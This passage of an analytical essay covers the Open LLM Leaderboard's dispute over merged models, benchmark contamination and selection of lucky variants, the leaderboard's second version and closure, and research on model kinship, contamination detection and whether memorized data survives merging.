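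Fourrier answered that the reasons for hiding merges all concerned lineage. Someone who fine-tunes a Llama model starts from one known base model and knows what is in the fine-tuning data. But the leaderboard now had "merges of merges of merges of deleted models", whose history was almost impossible to reconstruct and which makers could easily contaminate by accident. She had also observed that after a few rounds of merging and fine-tuning, benchmark results often did not carry over to actual use. In the flagging thread she gave two further reasons. Some users had flooded the board with merges, and most visitors wanted a model to use or fine-tune, so unclear licences were a drawback.

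Another participant in that thread thought merges were often good but still made the ranking less useful. A merge involves no new dataset or training method, so seeing one in first place tells a reader little about which training works best. This objection doesn't depend on merges being contaminated.

The lineage argument is convincing for a model with ten undocumented ancestors but much weaker for a merge of two well-documented fine-tunes. Hugging Face hid both kinds, while it continued to show ordinary fine-tunes with undisclosed training data, which can be just as hard to trace. Hiding all merges was a crude rule, but a small team could apply it without investigating each model.

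gate369 came round to part of this view. After reading more, the user blamed the practice of merging models that were already merges, and wrote that people should choose parents more responsibly. gate369 also thought that the leaderboard should keep its test questions private.

Others had defended the contaminated models themselves. In *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, one user reported that go-bruins-v2.1.1 was the best model they had found for fantasy role-play, better than many larger ones. Fourrier accepted that contamination might not matter much for that purpose. A leaked maths test makes a model's maths score misleading, but that score matters little to a player who wants good dialogue. Mino24she worried that hiding flagged models would attract too much suspicion, but could not think of a fairer way to present them. Mino24she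 also suggested a filter by model family that would name the original fine-tunes, so that teams such as the makers of Starling and OpenChat got credit for the work the merges were built on. Fourrier liked the idea but did not know if it was feasible.

### Contamination, cheating and selection

Users who accused one another of gaming the leaderboard meant at least three different things. Two of them fell under Fourrier's definition of contamination, and both can inflate a score in the same way. In accidental contamination, a maker unknowingly trains on test questions or merges in a model that was trained on them. In deliberate contamination, the maker trains on test data on purpose.

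Selection among variants requires no leaked questions at all. A maker produces many versions of a model, tests them and promotes the one with the highest score. Every score contains some luck, and the winner will usually have had more of it than the others. Suppose that $n$ models are equally good, with a true score of $\mu$, and that each measured score has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected score of the apparent winner is

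$$E[\max(s_1,\ldots,s_n)]=\mu+c_n\sigma,$$

where $c_n$ depends only on the number of models. For 20 models $c_n$ is about 1.87, so with noise of 0.5 points the best one is expected to look about 0.9 points better than it is. With five models the expected gain is about 0.6 points, and with 100 it is still only about 1.25.

Real merges would probably gain less from luck alone. Twenty blends of the same two parents make many of the same mistakes on a benchmark, so their noise is not independent. But a maker who adjusts merge settings to raise benchmark scores may find settings that suit those questions and little else. A contamination test that looks for memorized text could miss this. *ConStat* (2024), a study of contamination detection, suggested that selection might explain inflated scores among the top 7B models, since the leaderboard had thousands of entries and people often chose merge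 settings by benchmark performance.

Accidental contamination is the best documented of these practices, because of the TruthfulQA leak. MichaelKarpe showed that some makers also merged Turdus even though its own maker had disclosed the contamination. Phil337 claimed that people were secretly contaminating models to climb the ranking, which may be true of some, but gave no proof against any particular maker.

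The evidence that makers picked the best-scoring of many variants is incomplete. Hugging Face confirmed that users sometimes submitted many variants at once, and Phil337 had seen the numbered versions appear. But nobody recorded how many versions a maker had tried before promoting one, so it is impossible to calculate how much luck added to that model's score. A maker could also run the public benchmarks privately and submit only the version that scored highest.

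Better evidence of selection came from Chatbot Arena, a different ranking that shows users two anonymous answers to the same prompt and ranks models by the users' votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models.

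To measure the effect of luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so the 17-point gap is unsurprising, but a company allowed to choose would still have published the 1069. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The typical gain from more variants is less certain because the paper's simulation results are inconsistent. A summary gives about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. The paper discloses that eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the Arena.

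The Arena's operators had already conceded, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model it entered had been customized to appeal to human voters. They changed their policies as a result.

Unlike the Arena, the Open LLM Leaderboard had a safeguard against selective reporting. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that its results were public and that nobody could change them after submission, which discouraged the practice. A maker who submitted 20 versions of a model could not withdraw the 19 that scored worse, so anyone who looked for them could see the selection. The winner's score was still not corrected for it.

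### The second version and the closure

Hugging Face replaced all six benchmarks in June 2024. Its post *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives three reasons. Models had reached baseline human performance on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC. Some newer models showed signs of contamination, particularly on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, parts of which had ended up in fine-tuning datasets. Some benchmarks also contained errors. MMLU had wrong answers, and a formatting rule in the GSM8K test had unfairly lowered the scores of wordy models.

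The new benchmarks were harder, and some were less exposed to leaks. GPQA consists of science questions written by experts, and its creators restrict access to them to reduce the risk that models train on them. MuSR consists of long puzzles generated by an algorithm, such as murder mysteries of about a thousand words. MMLU-Pro is a corrected, harder version of MMLU with ten answer choices instead of four. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The other two were the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of school competition questions, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks.

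Hugging Face also changed the way it calculated the average. If $s$ is the raw score on a benchmark and $b$ is the score expected from random guessing, the new score is

$$s'=100\times\frac{s-b}{100-b}.$$

On a test with two choices per question, $b$ is 50, so a raw score of 52 becomes 4. Under the old method, a model could get half the points on such a test by guessing. In Hugging Face's example, model A scores 0 on a written test and 52 on a two-choice test, while model B scores 10 and 40. A has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. The new method counts scores below chance as 0, which gives B the higher average, 5 to 2.

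Other changes dealt with the number of submissions. Hugging Face had evaluated more than 7,500 models, many of which the community hardly used, and some high-ranking ones had gone through more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning or merging. The first version of the leaderboard had generally tested models in the order they arrived. In the second, users voted on which to test first, and a "maintainer's choice" list highlighted models picked by the staff and the community. The new version's initial top ten came entirely from companies, led by Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct with 43.02 points. Hugging Face had started with the models on its list, so this ranking is not evidence that merges did badly on the new tests.

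The week after the launch, *Benchmarks 201*, an episode of the podcast Latent Space, reported that some models had moved up or down by as many as 50 places, and gave overfitting or contamination as the most likely reason. Some of the movement may instead reflect the different skills the new benchmarks measure. Fourrier told the podcast that startups sometimes thanked her team because a high rank had helped them raise money, so not all the contestants were hobbyists competing for status. She expected the new benchmarks to stop being useful too, partly because of cheating but largely because models were improving so quickly.

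The argument about tags continued in *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*. fblgit, who had called the earlier flagging a witch hunt, now complained that some submitters described their models as merges on the model card but entered them as non-merged. fblgit wanted Hugging Face to either enforce the category or abolish it, since running a script on two downloaded models was very different from training one. Hugging Face agreed that the two were different and offered to flag any examples. fblgit named Rombos-LLM-V2.5-Qwen-32b but doubted that a flag was appropriate, because the model was not contaminated and only needed the right label.

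According to Kearns, the leaderboard stopped accepting submissions on 13 March 2025, when its second version had results for 4,576 models. Kearns cites Fourrier's explanation that the six benchmarks had become obsolete because they did not test newer models' reasoning or their ability to carry out multi-step tasks with tools. This explanation did not mention merges or contamination. The next day burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead" and recommended several others, with Chatbot Arena as the first place to look. One user replied angrily that Hugging Face should have changed the test questions every few months instead, and that independent developers now had nowhere to compare their models with those of large companies. Fourrier puts the total at 11,000 models over two years, and Hugging Face has archived the results of both versions.

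## What benchmark data and controlled experiments found

Labonne later automated merging with AutoMerger, a program on Hugging Face that picked two models at random from the leaderboard's top 20 and merged them. According to the blog post *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging*, the program chose SLERP with 40% probability and DARE-TIES (mergekit's `dare_ties`) with 60%, and used the same settings for every merge of a given type. Its merges are better data than the hobbyists' own because nobody picked the pairs or tuned the settings to raise a score.

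The post's author collected 110 of these models, 61 made with SLERP and 49 with DARE-TIES, along with their scores on the four parts of the Nous suite. If AutoMerger chose DARE-TIES with a probability of 60%, about 66 of the 110 should have used it. The actual count is 17 lower, a gap of more than three standard deviations, so the 110 are probably not a random sample of AutoMerger's output. Bad DARE-TIES merges may have been less likely to reach the ranking that the author copied the scores from, or Labonne may have changed the probabilities.

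DARE-TIES produced slightly more poor models than SLERP, which seemed to produce more of the very good ones, though not consistently. The pattern remained when the author kept only the 94 merges whose base model appeared in both groups. The author still called the comparison not very informative, because the dataset was small and covered only two-model merges. The merges also had much in common, since five models served as the base for 47 of the 110.

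Merges that scored higher on TruthfulQA tended to score lower on the other tests, especially GPT4All and AGIEval. If merging simply added up general ability, the scores should rise together. The leaked TruthfulQA prompts could explain this, as could models denying more statements, which Phil337 noted can raise the score. But the way the parents were selected could produce the same pattern without any leak. They all came from the top 20, which a model can reach with a very high TruthfulQA score despite weaker results elsewhere. Their merges may have inherited that trade-off.

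### Model kinship and the plateau

Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, studied whether the similarity of two parents predicts how well their merge will do. They define kinship as the similarity of the parents' task vectors,

$$r=\operatorname{sim}(\theta_1-\theta_{\text{base}},\ \theta_2-\theta_{\text{base}}),$$

and try three measures of similarity. With more than two parents, they average over all pairs. Merge gain is the merged model's average benchmark score minus the mean of its parents' averages:

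$$\text{Gain}=\bar P_{\text{merged}}-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bar P_i.$$

A merge can have a positive gain over its parents' average and still score below the better parent. If the parents score 60 and 70 and the merge scores 67, the gain is +2, but the merge is three points below the better parent.

The researchers applied these definitions to community merges of Mistral-7B, using the leaderboard's six benchmarks.

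| Measure of similarity | Correlation with gain | p-value | Correlation with size of gain, ignoring sign | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | −0.50 | 0.063 | −0.59 | 0.023 |
| Cosine similarity | −0.45 | 0.098 | −0.66 | 0.008 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.46 | 0.091 | 0.67 | 0.007 |

The signs are reversed for distance because a larger distance means less similarity. Merges of more similar models tended to have smaller gains, but none of the correlations with the gain reaches the usual 0.05 threshold. The correlations with the size of the gain, regardless of its sign, do reach it. This is almost inevitable, because merging two nearly identical parents produces a model nearly identical to both, with a gain close to zero. The correlations and p-values together imply a sample of only about 15 merges.

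Hu and colleagues then traced two lines of ancestry, one of 14 merges and one of 12, for YamShadow Experiment28-7B, a model by Labonne that was among the leaderboard's best merges. In both lines, scores rose quickly and then levelled off. Five merges in the first line brought an average improvement of only 0.57 points, and three in the second brought only 0.36. Kinship rose along with the scores, and the best models were closely related to each other. The researchers compare this to inbreeding, since merging models that are already alike adds little.

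Inherited contamination would produce much the same pattern. A merge might score higher than earlier models because it combined their skills, or because it had picked up memorized test questions from more ancestors. Either way, gains would slow once all the available parents shared the same ancestors. The data consist of scores on the disputed benchmarks, so they cannot distinguish the two explanations. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that community data may contain noise and user bias, but do not discuss contamination.

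### Testing the leaders on new questions

One way to separate them is to ask new questions of the same kind. *ConStat* defines contamination by its effect, as a benchmark score higher than a model's performance on comparable questions would predict. Its researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write about 1,000 new questions for each of four benchmarks. They tested 20 models from established developers on the old and new questions, and fitted a curve $H$ that converts a score on the new ones into an expected score on the original benchmark. The estimated inflation for a model $M$ is

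$$\delta=S_{\text{original}}(M)-H\big(S_{\text{new}}(M)\big).$$

The method detected 98% of the models that the researchers had contaminated on purpose.

They then tested the three highest-ranked 7B models on the leaderboard as of 4 May 2024. One of them, Experiment26-7B, was the base model in ten of the 110 AutoMerger merges. The detailed results show GSM8K scores inflated by 7.2 to 7.6 points, although the main text gives about nine. Experiment26-7B scored 74.5, so its corrected score would be about 67.

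Mistral-7B, the base model for most 7B merges, scored only 39.0 on the same benchmark, with an estimated inflation of 8.3 points. The leading models' GSM8K scores were therefore no more inflated than Mistral-7B's. After correction, Experiment26-7B still scored more than twice as high as Mistral-7B, about 67 against 31. Most of its improvement in arithmetic seems to carry over to new questions, though the improvement may come from fine-tuning rather than merging.

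*ConStat* also compared each benchmark with a different existing test of the same skill, and the gaps were much larger. On GSM8K they were 29 to 30 points, but the comparison test, MathQA, requires an immediate multiple-choice answer with no room for working, and Microsoft's Phi-2 had a gap of 36 points. The gap of about 22 points on ARC is harder to dismiss, because the largest that *ConStat* reports for any other model is 12.6. Makers may have tuned or selected these models for ARC's style of question.

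The three models scored 74.53, 74.53 and 74.68 on GSM8K, which suggests that they were near-copies of each other, so these are not really three separate results. *ConStat* also did not test TruthfulQA or Winogrande, the benchmarks with the best evidence of leaks.

### Controlled merges of known parents

Experiments that start from well-known models avoid most of the uncertainty about ancestry. Hu and colleagues merged three fine-tunes of Mistral-7B: Mistral AI's Instruct model, the mathematics model MetaMath and the chat model OpenChat. They tested the merged models on Winogrande, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. OpenChat, the best of the three parents, averaged 66.28.

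| How the three models were combined | Average score |
|---|---|
| TIES, all at once | 50.37 |
| Plain weighted average, all at once | 67.66 |
| DARE-TIES, all at once | 68.05 |
| SLERP, one after another, in three different orders | 58.84, 61.35, 68.11 |
| Repeated SLERP merges of random pairs | 68.55 |
| Repeated SLERP merges of the best models ("greedy") | 68.72 |
| Greedy merging guided by kinship | 69.13 |

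The order of the SLERP merges changed the result by more than nine points. TIES failed because its GSM8K score fell to 8.79, probably due to poorly chosen settings.

Greedy merging reached 68.72 in the second generation and then stopped improving. The kinship method also merged the best model with a distant relative, and reached 69.13 in the fifth generation. The 0.41-point difference is weak evidence for the method. The three tests together have about 3,400 questions, which gives each average a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, although models that answer the same questions share some of that error. The kinship run also included 15 merges against 11, which gave it more chances of a high score by luck, and the researchers chose parents by the same scores they reported. The largest gain in the experiment, +2.16, came from two parents with a kinship of 0.93, which does not fit the inbreeding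 theory well.

The experiment provides reasonable evidence that repeated merging can help, since even random pairs ended up more than two points above the best parent.

In a medical example without the complicated ancestry of the leaderboard models, Goddard and colleagues merged Llama-2-7B-Chat with Meditron-7B, a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained further on a large collection of medical texts. The SLERP merge and the plain weighted average both beat the two parent models on all six benchmarks, three medical and three general. On one of them, questions from the US medical licensing exam (USMLE), the SLERP merge scored 39.20, against 38.40 for Meditron and 35.90 for the chat model.

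DARE-TIES did much worse. In Goddard and colleagues' table, the DARE-TIES merge scored 36.37 on the USMLE questions, about two points below Meditron, although they write that all the merged models outperformed Meditron on the medical benchmarks. It also scored below the chat model on five of the six benchmarks. This is probably because DARE works badly when training has changed the weights a lot, as Yu and colleagues had found for models trained further on large amounts of new text.

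Results for newer models are less favourable to merging. In *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, Sigrist and Waldis (2025) merged the Instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B with its Coder and Math versions and tested the results on five of the six benchmarks from the leaderboard's second version. The merges mostly scored between their two parents. SLERP was the best method, while TIES and DARE-TIES were the worst and often fell below both parents, although the researchers had expected the more complex methods to do better. They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity and found that merges often encoded more information about word and sentence structure than either parent, but this had little connection with their benchmark scores.

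### Merging random public fine-tunes

Hobbyists usually merged models with overlapping purposes, rather than, for example, a medical model with a chat model. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested such merges on a large scale. It used 12 public fine-tunes each of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, all from Hugging Face. The mix included a home-automation model, an evaluator of offers from the television show *Shark Tank* and one of Labonne's models.

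For each of the four, the researchers drew 15 random sets each of two, four, six, eight and ten fine-tunes, plus the single set of all 12. They merged the same sets with every method and averaged each merge's accuracy on 16 benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and Winogrande.

The researchers tested six methods, among them TIES and Task Arithmetic, which adds up the task vectors. Model Stock stays closer to the starting model when the fine-tunes disagree. TSV-Merge, Iso-C and Subspace Boosting break the weight changes down into their main directions and adjust those. Subspace Boosting is an add-on, which they combined with Task Arithmetic and with TIES. The table gives the average change from the starting model in percentage points and, in brackets, the share of merges that beat the starting model.

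| Method | 2 fine-tunes | 6 fine-tunes | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Arithmetic | −0.02 (49%) | +0.74 (100%) | +1.02 (100%) |
| TIES | +0.11 (78%) | +0.18 (87%) | +0.13 (75%) |
| Model Stock | +0.02 (53%) | +0.09 (82%) | +0.13 (100%) |
| Task Arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 (23%) | −0.37 (63%) | +1.07 (100%) |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 (72%) | +0.31 (97%) | +0.36 (100%) |
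| TSV-Merge | −1.41 (22%) | −2.04 (8%) | −2.36 (0%) |
| Iso-C | −0.47 (33%) | −1.97 (12%) | −5.36 (0%) |

Only Task Arithmetic reliably improved on the starting model, and it needed about six fine-tunes to do so. The average gain was at most about one point. Strong fine-tunes don't explain the gain, because only a quarter of them beat the starting model, and on average they scored 1.11 points below it. With two fine-tunes, the number used in every SLERP merge, Task Arithmetic only matched the starting model.

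The perfect success rates are slightly less impressive than they look, because any two sets of ten drawn from the same 12 models share at least eight models. TIES may also have been at a disadvantage. The researchers kept only the largest 10% of changes, compared with 50% in Labonne's example, and multiplied the result by 0.1, so the merge could hardly move away from the starting model.

Hitit and colleagues think the worst methods failed because they moved the weights too far. Iso-C and TSV-Merge ended up much further from the starting model than the others. This agrees with *MergeBench* (2025), which found that merged models kept more of the base model's knowledge when the combined changes were scaled down, and less with DARE's random dropping. Conflict between the parent models also seems to matter, since Hitit and colleagues lost almost nothing when they merged models from two clearly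 separate fields, mathematics and medicine.

They also report that Task Arithmetic beat the best individual fine-tune for three of the four starting models. That comparison seems to contain an error, because in the same table 75% of the individual Qwen3 4B fine-tunes beat the supposed best one. The comparison with the starting models doesn't have this problem.

The study did not test SLERP or DARE, the two methods AutoMerger used, so it provides no direct evidence about them. The best controlled evidence on them comes from smaller experiments by Hu, Goddard, Sigrist and their colleagues, in which SLERP did well when the order was right and DARE-TIES was inconsistent.

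### Whether memorized text survives a merge

No published experiment seems to have trained models on leaked benchmark questions, merged them and measured how much of the score inflation remained. Such an experiment would only need to add a merging step to the method in *ConStat*, which trained models on half of a benchmark and used the other half to measure the true inflation.

The closest experiment used news articles. Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, fine-tuned several copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 3,000 articles each. All the copies saw the same 1,000 articles, and each also saw 2,000 of its own. The researchers then averaged the copies' weights. They measured memorization much as the contamination test on trinity-v1 did, with the original GPT-2 as the reference model:

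$$\text{LR}(x)=\frac{p(x;\theta_{\text{original}})}{p(x;\theta_{\text{new}})}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the new model has memorized the article no more than the original had, and a lower ratio means more memorization.

| Model | Articles that one parent saw | Articles that all parents saw |
|---|---|---|
| Single fine-tune | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Merge of two | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Merge of three | 0.66 | 0.24 |
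| Merge of four | 0.76 | 0.24 |

Merged models retained almost everything that all their parents had memorized, but each additional model in the merge reduced how much they retained of what only one parent had memorized. When the parents were trained for five rounds instead of ten, a merge of three models had memorized the articles they shared exactly as well as the parents had.

Zaman and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained sentiment classifiers to use artificial shortcuts, such as choosing a label whenever a certain token appeared. Merging six models with different shortcuts removed nearly all of the shortcuts and slightly improved performance on the real task, but when two models shared a shortcut, it survived their merge. A tendency to deny statements, which can raise a TruthfulQA score, might also survive a merge if both parents have it.

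If this holds for larger models, merging a contaminated model with a clean one should reduce memorization of the test data, but merging two descendants of the same contaminated model should preserve it. The second case was probably common at the top of the leaderboard, where the best models were closely related. However, the experiment measured the probability of whole articles rather than the accuracy of answers. A multiple-choice score changes only when a different option becomes the most likely one, so it may not fall when memorization does.

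Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* that merging removes what only one parent has memorized. They trained image and language models on separate tasks for between 2 and 2,048 steps and merged them at each stage. Between 256 and 2,048 steps, the language models' accuracy on their own tasks rose from 78.2% to 81.9%, but the accuracy of the merged models fell by 4.5 points with TIES and 4.6 with DARE.

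The researchers traced this to difficult training examples, which the models memorized late in training. For the image models, they measured memorization by comparing a model's confidence on an example with and without that example in its training data. The difference grew from 0.21 at 256 steps to 0.45 at 2,048 for the hardest examples, but stayed near zero for easy ones. Merging disproportionately destroyed what the models had learned about the hard examples. The hardest 30% of examples made up more than half of those that the parent models classified correctly and the merged model got wrong.

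A model trained for a long time on leaked questions might therefore lose many of the answers when merged with unrelated models. This is less certain for the merges on the leaderboard, because their parents often shared the same leak. Many of those merges also used SLERP, which Horoi and colleagues did not test. The closest method they tested was plain averaging. Its results held steady with longer training when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights, but got worse when they trained only adapters.
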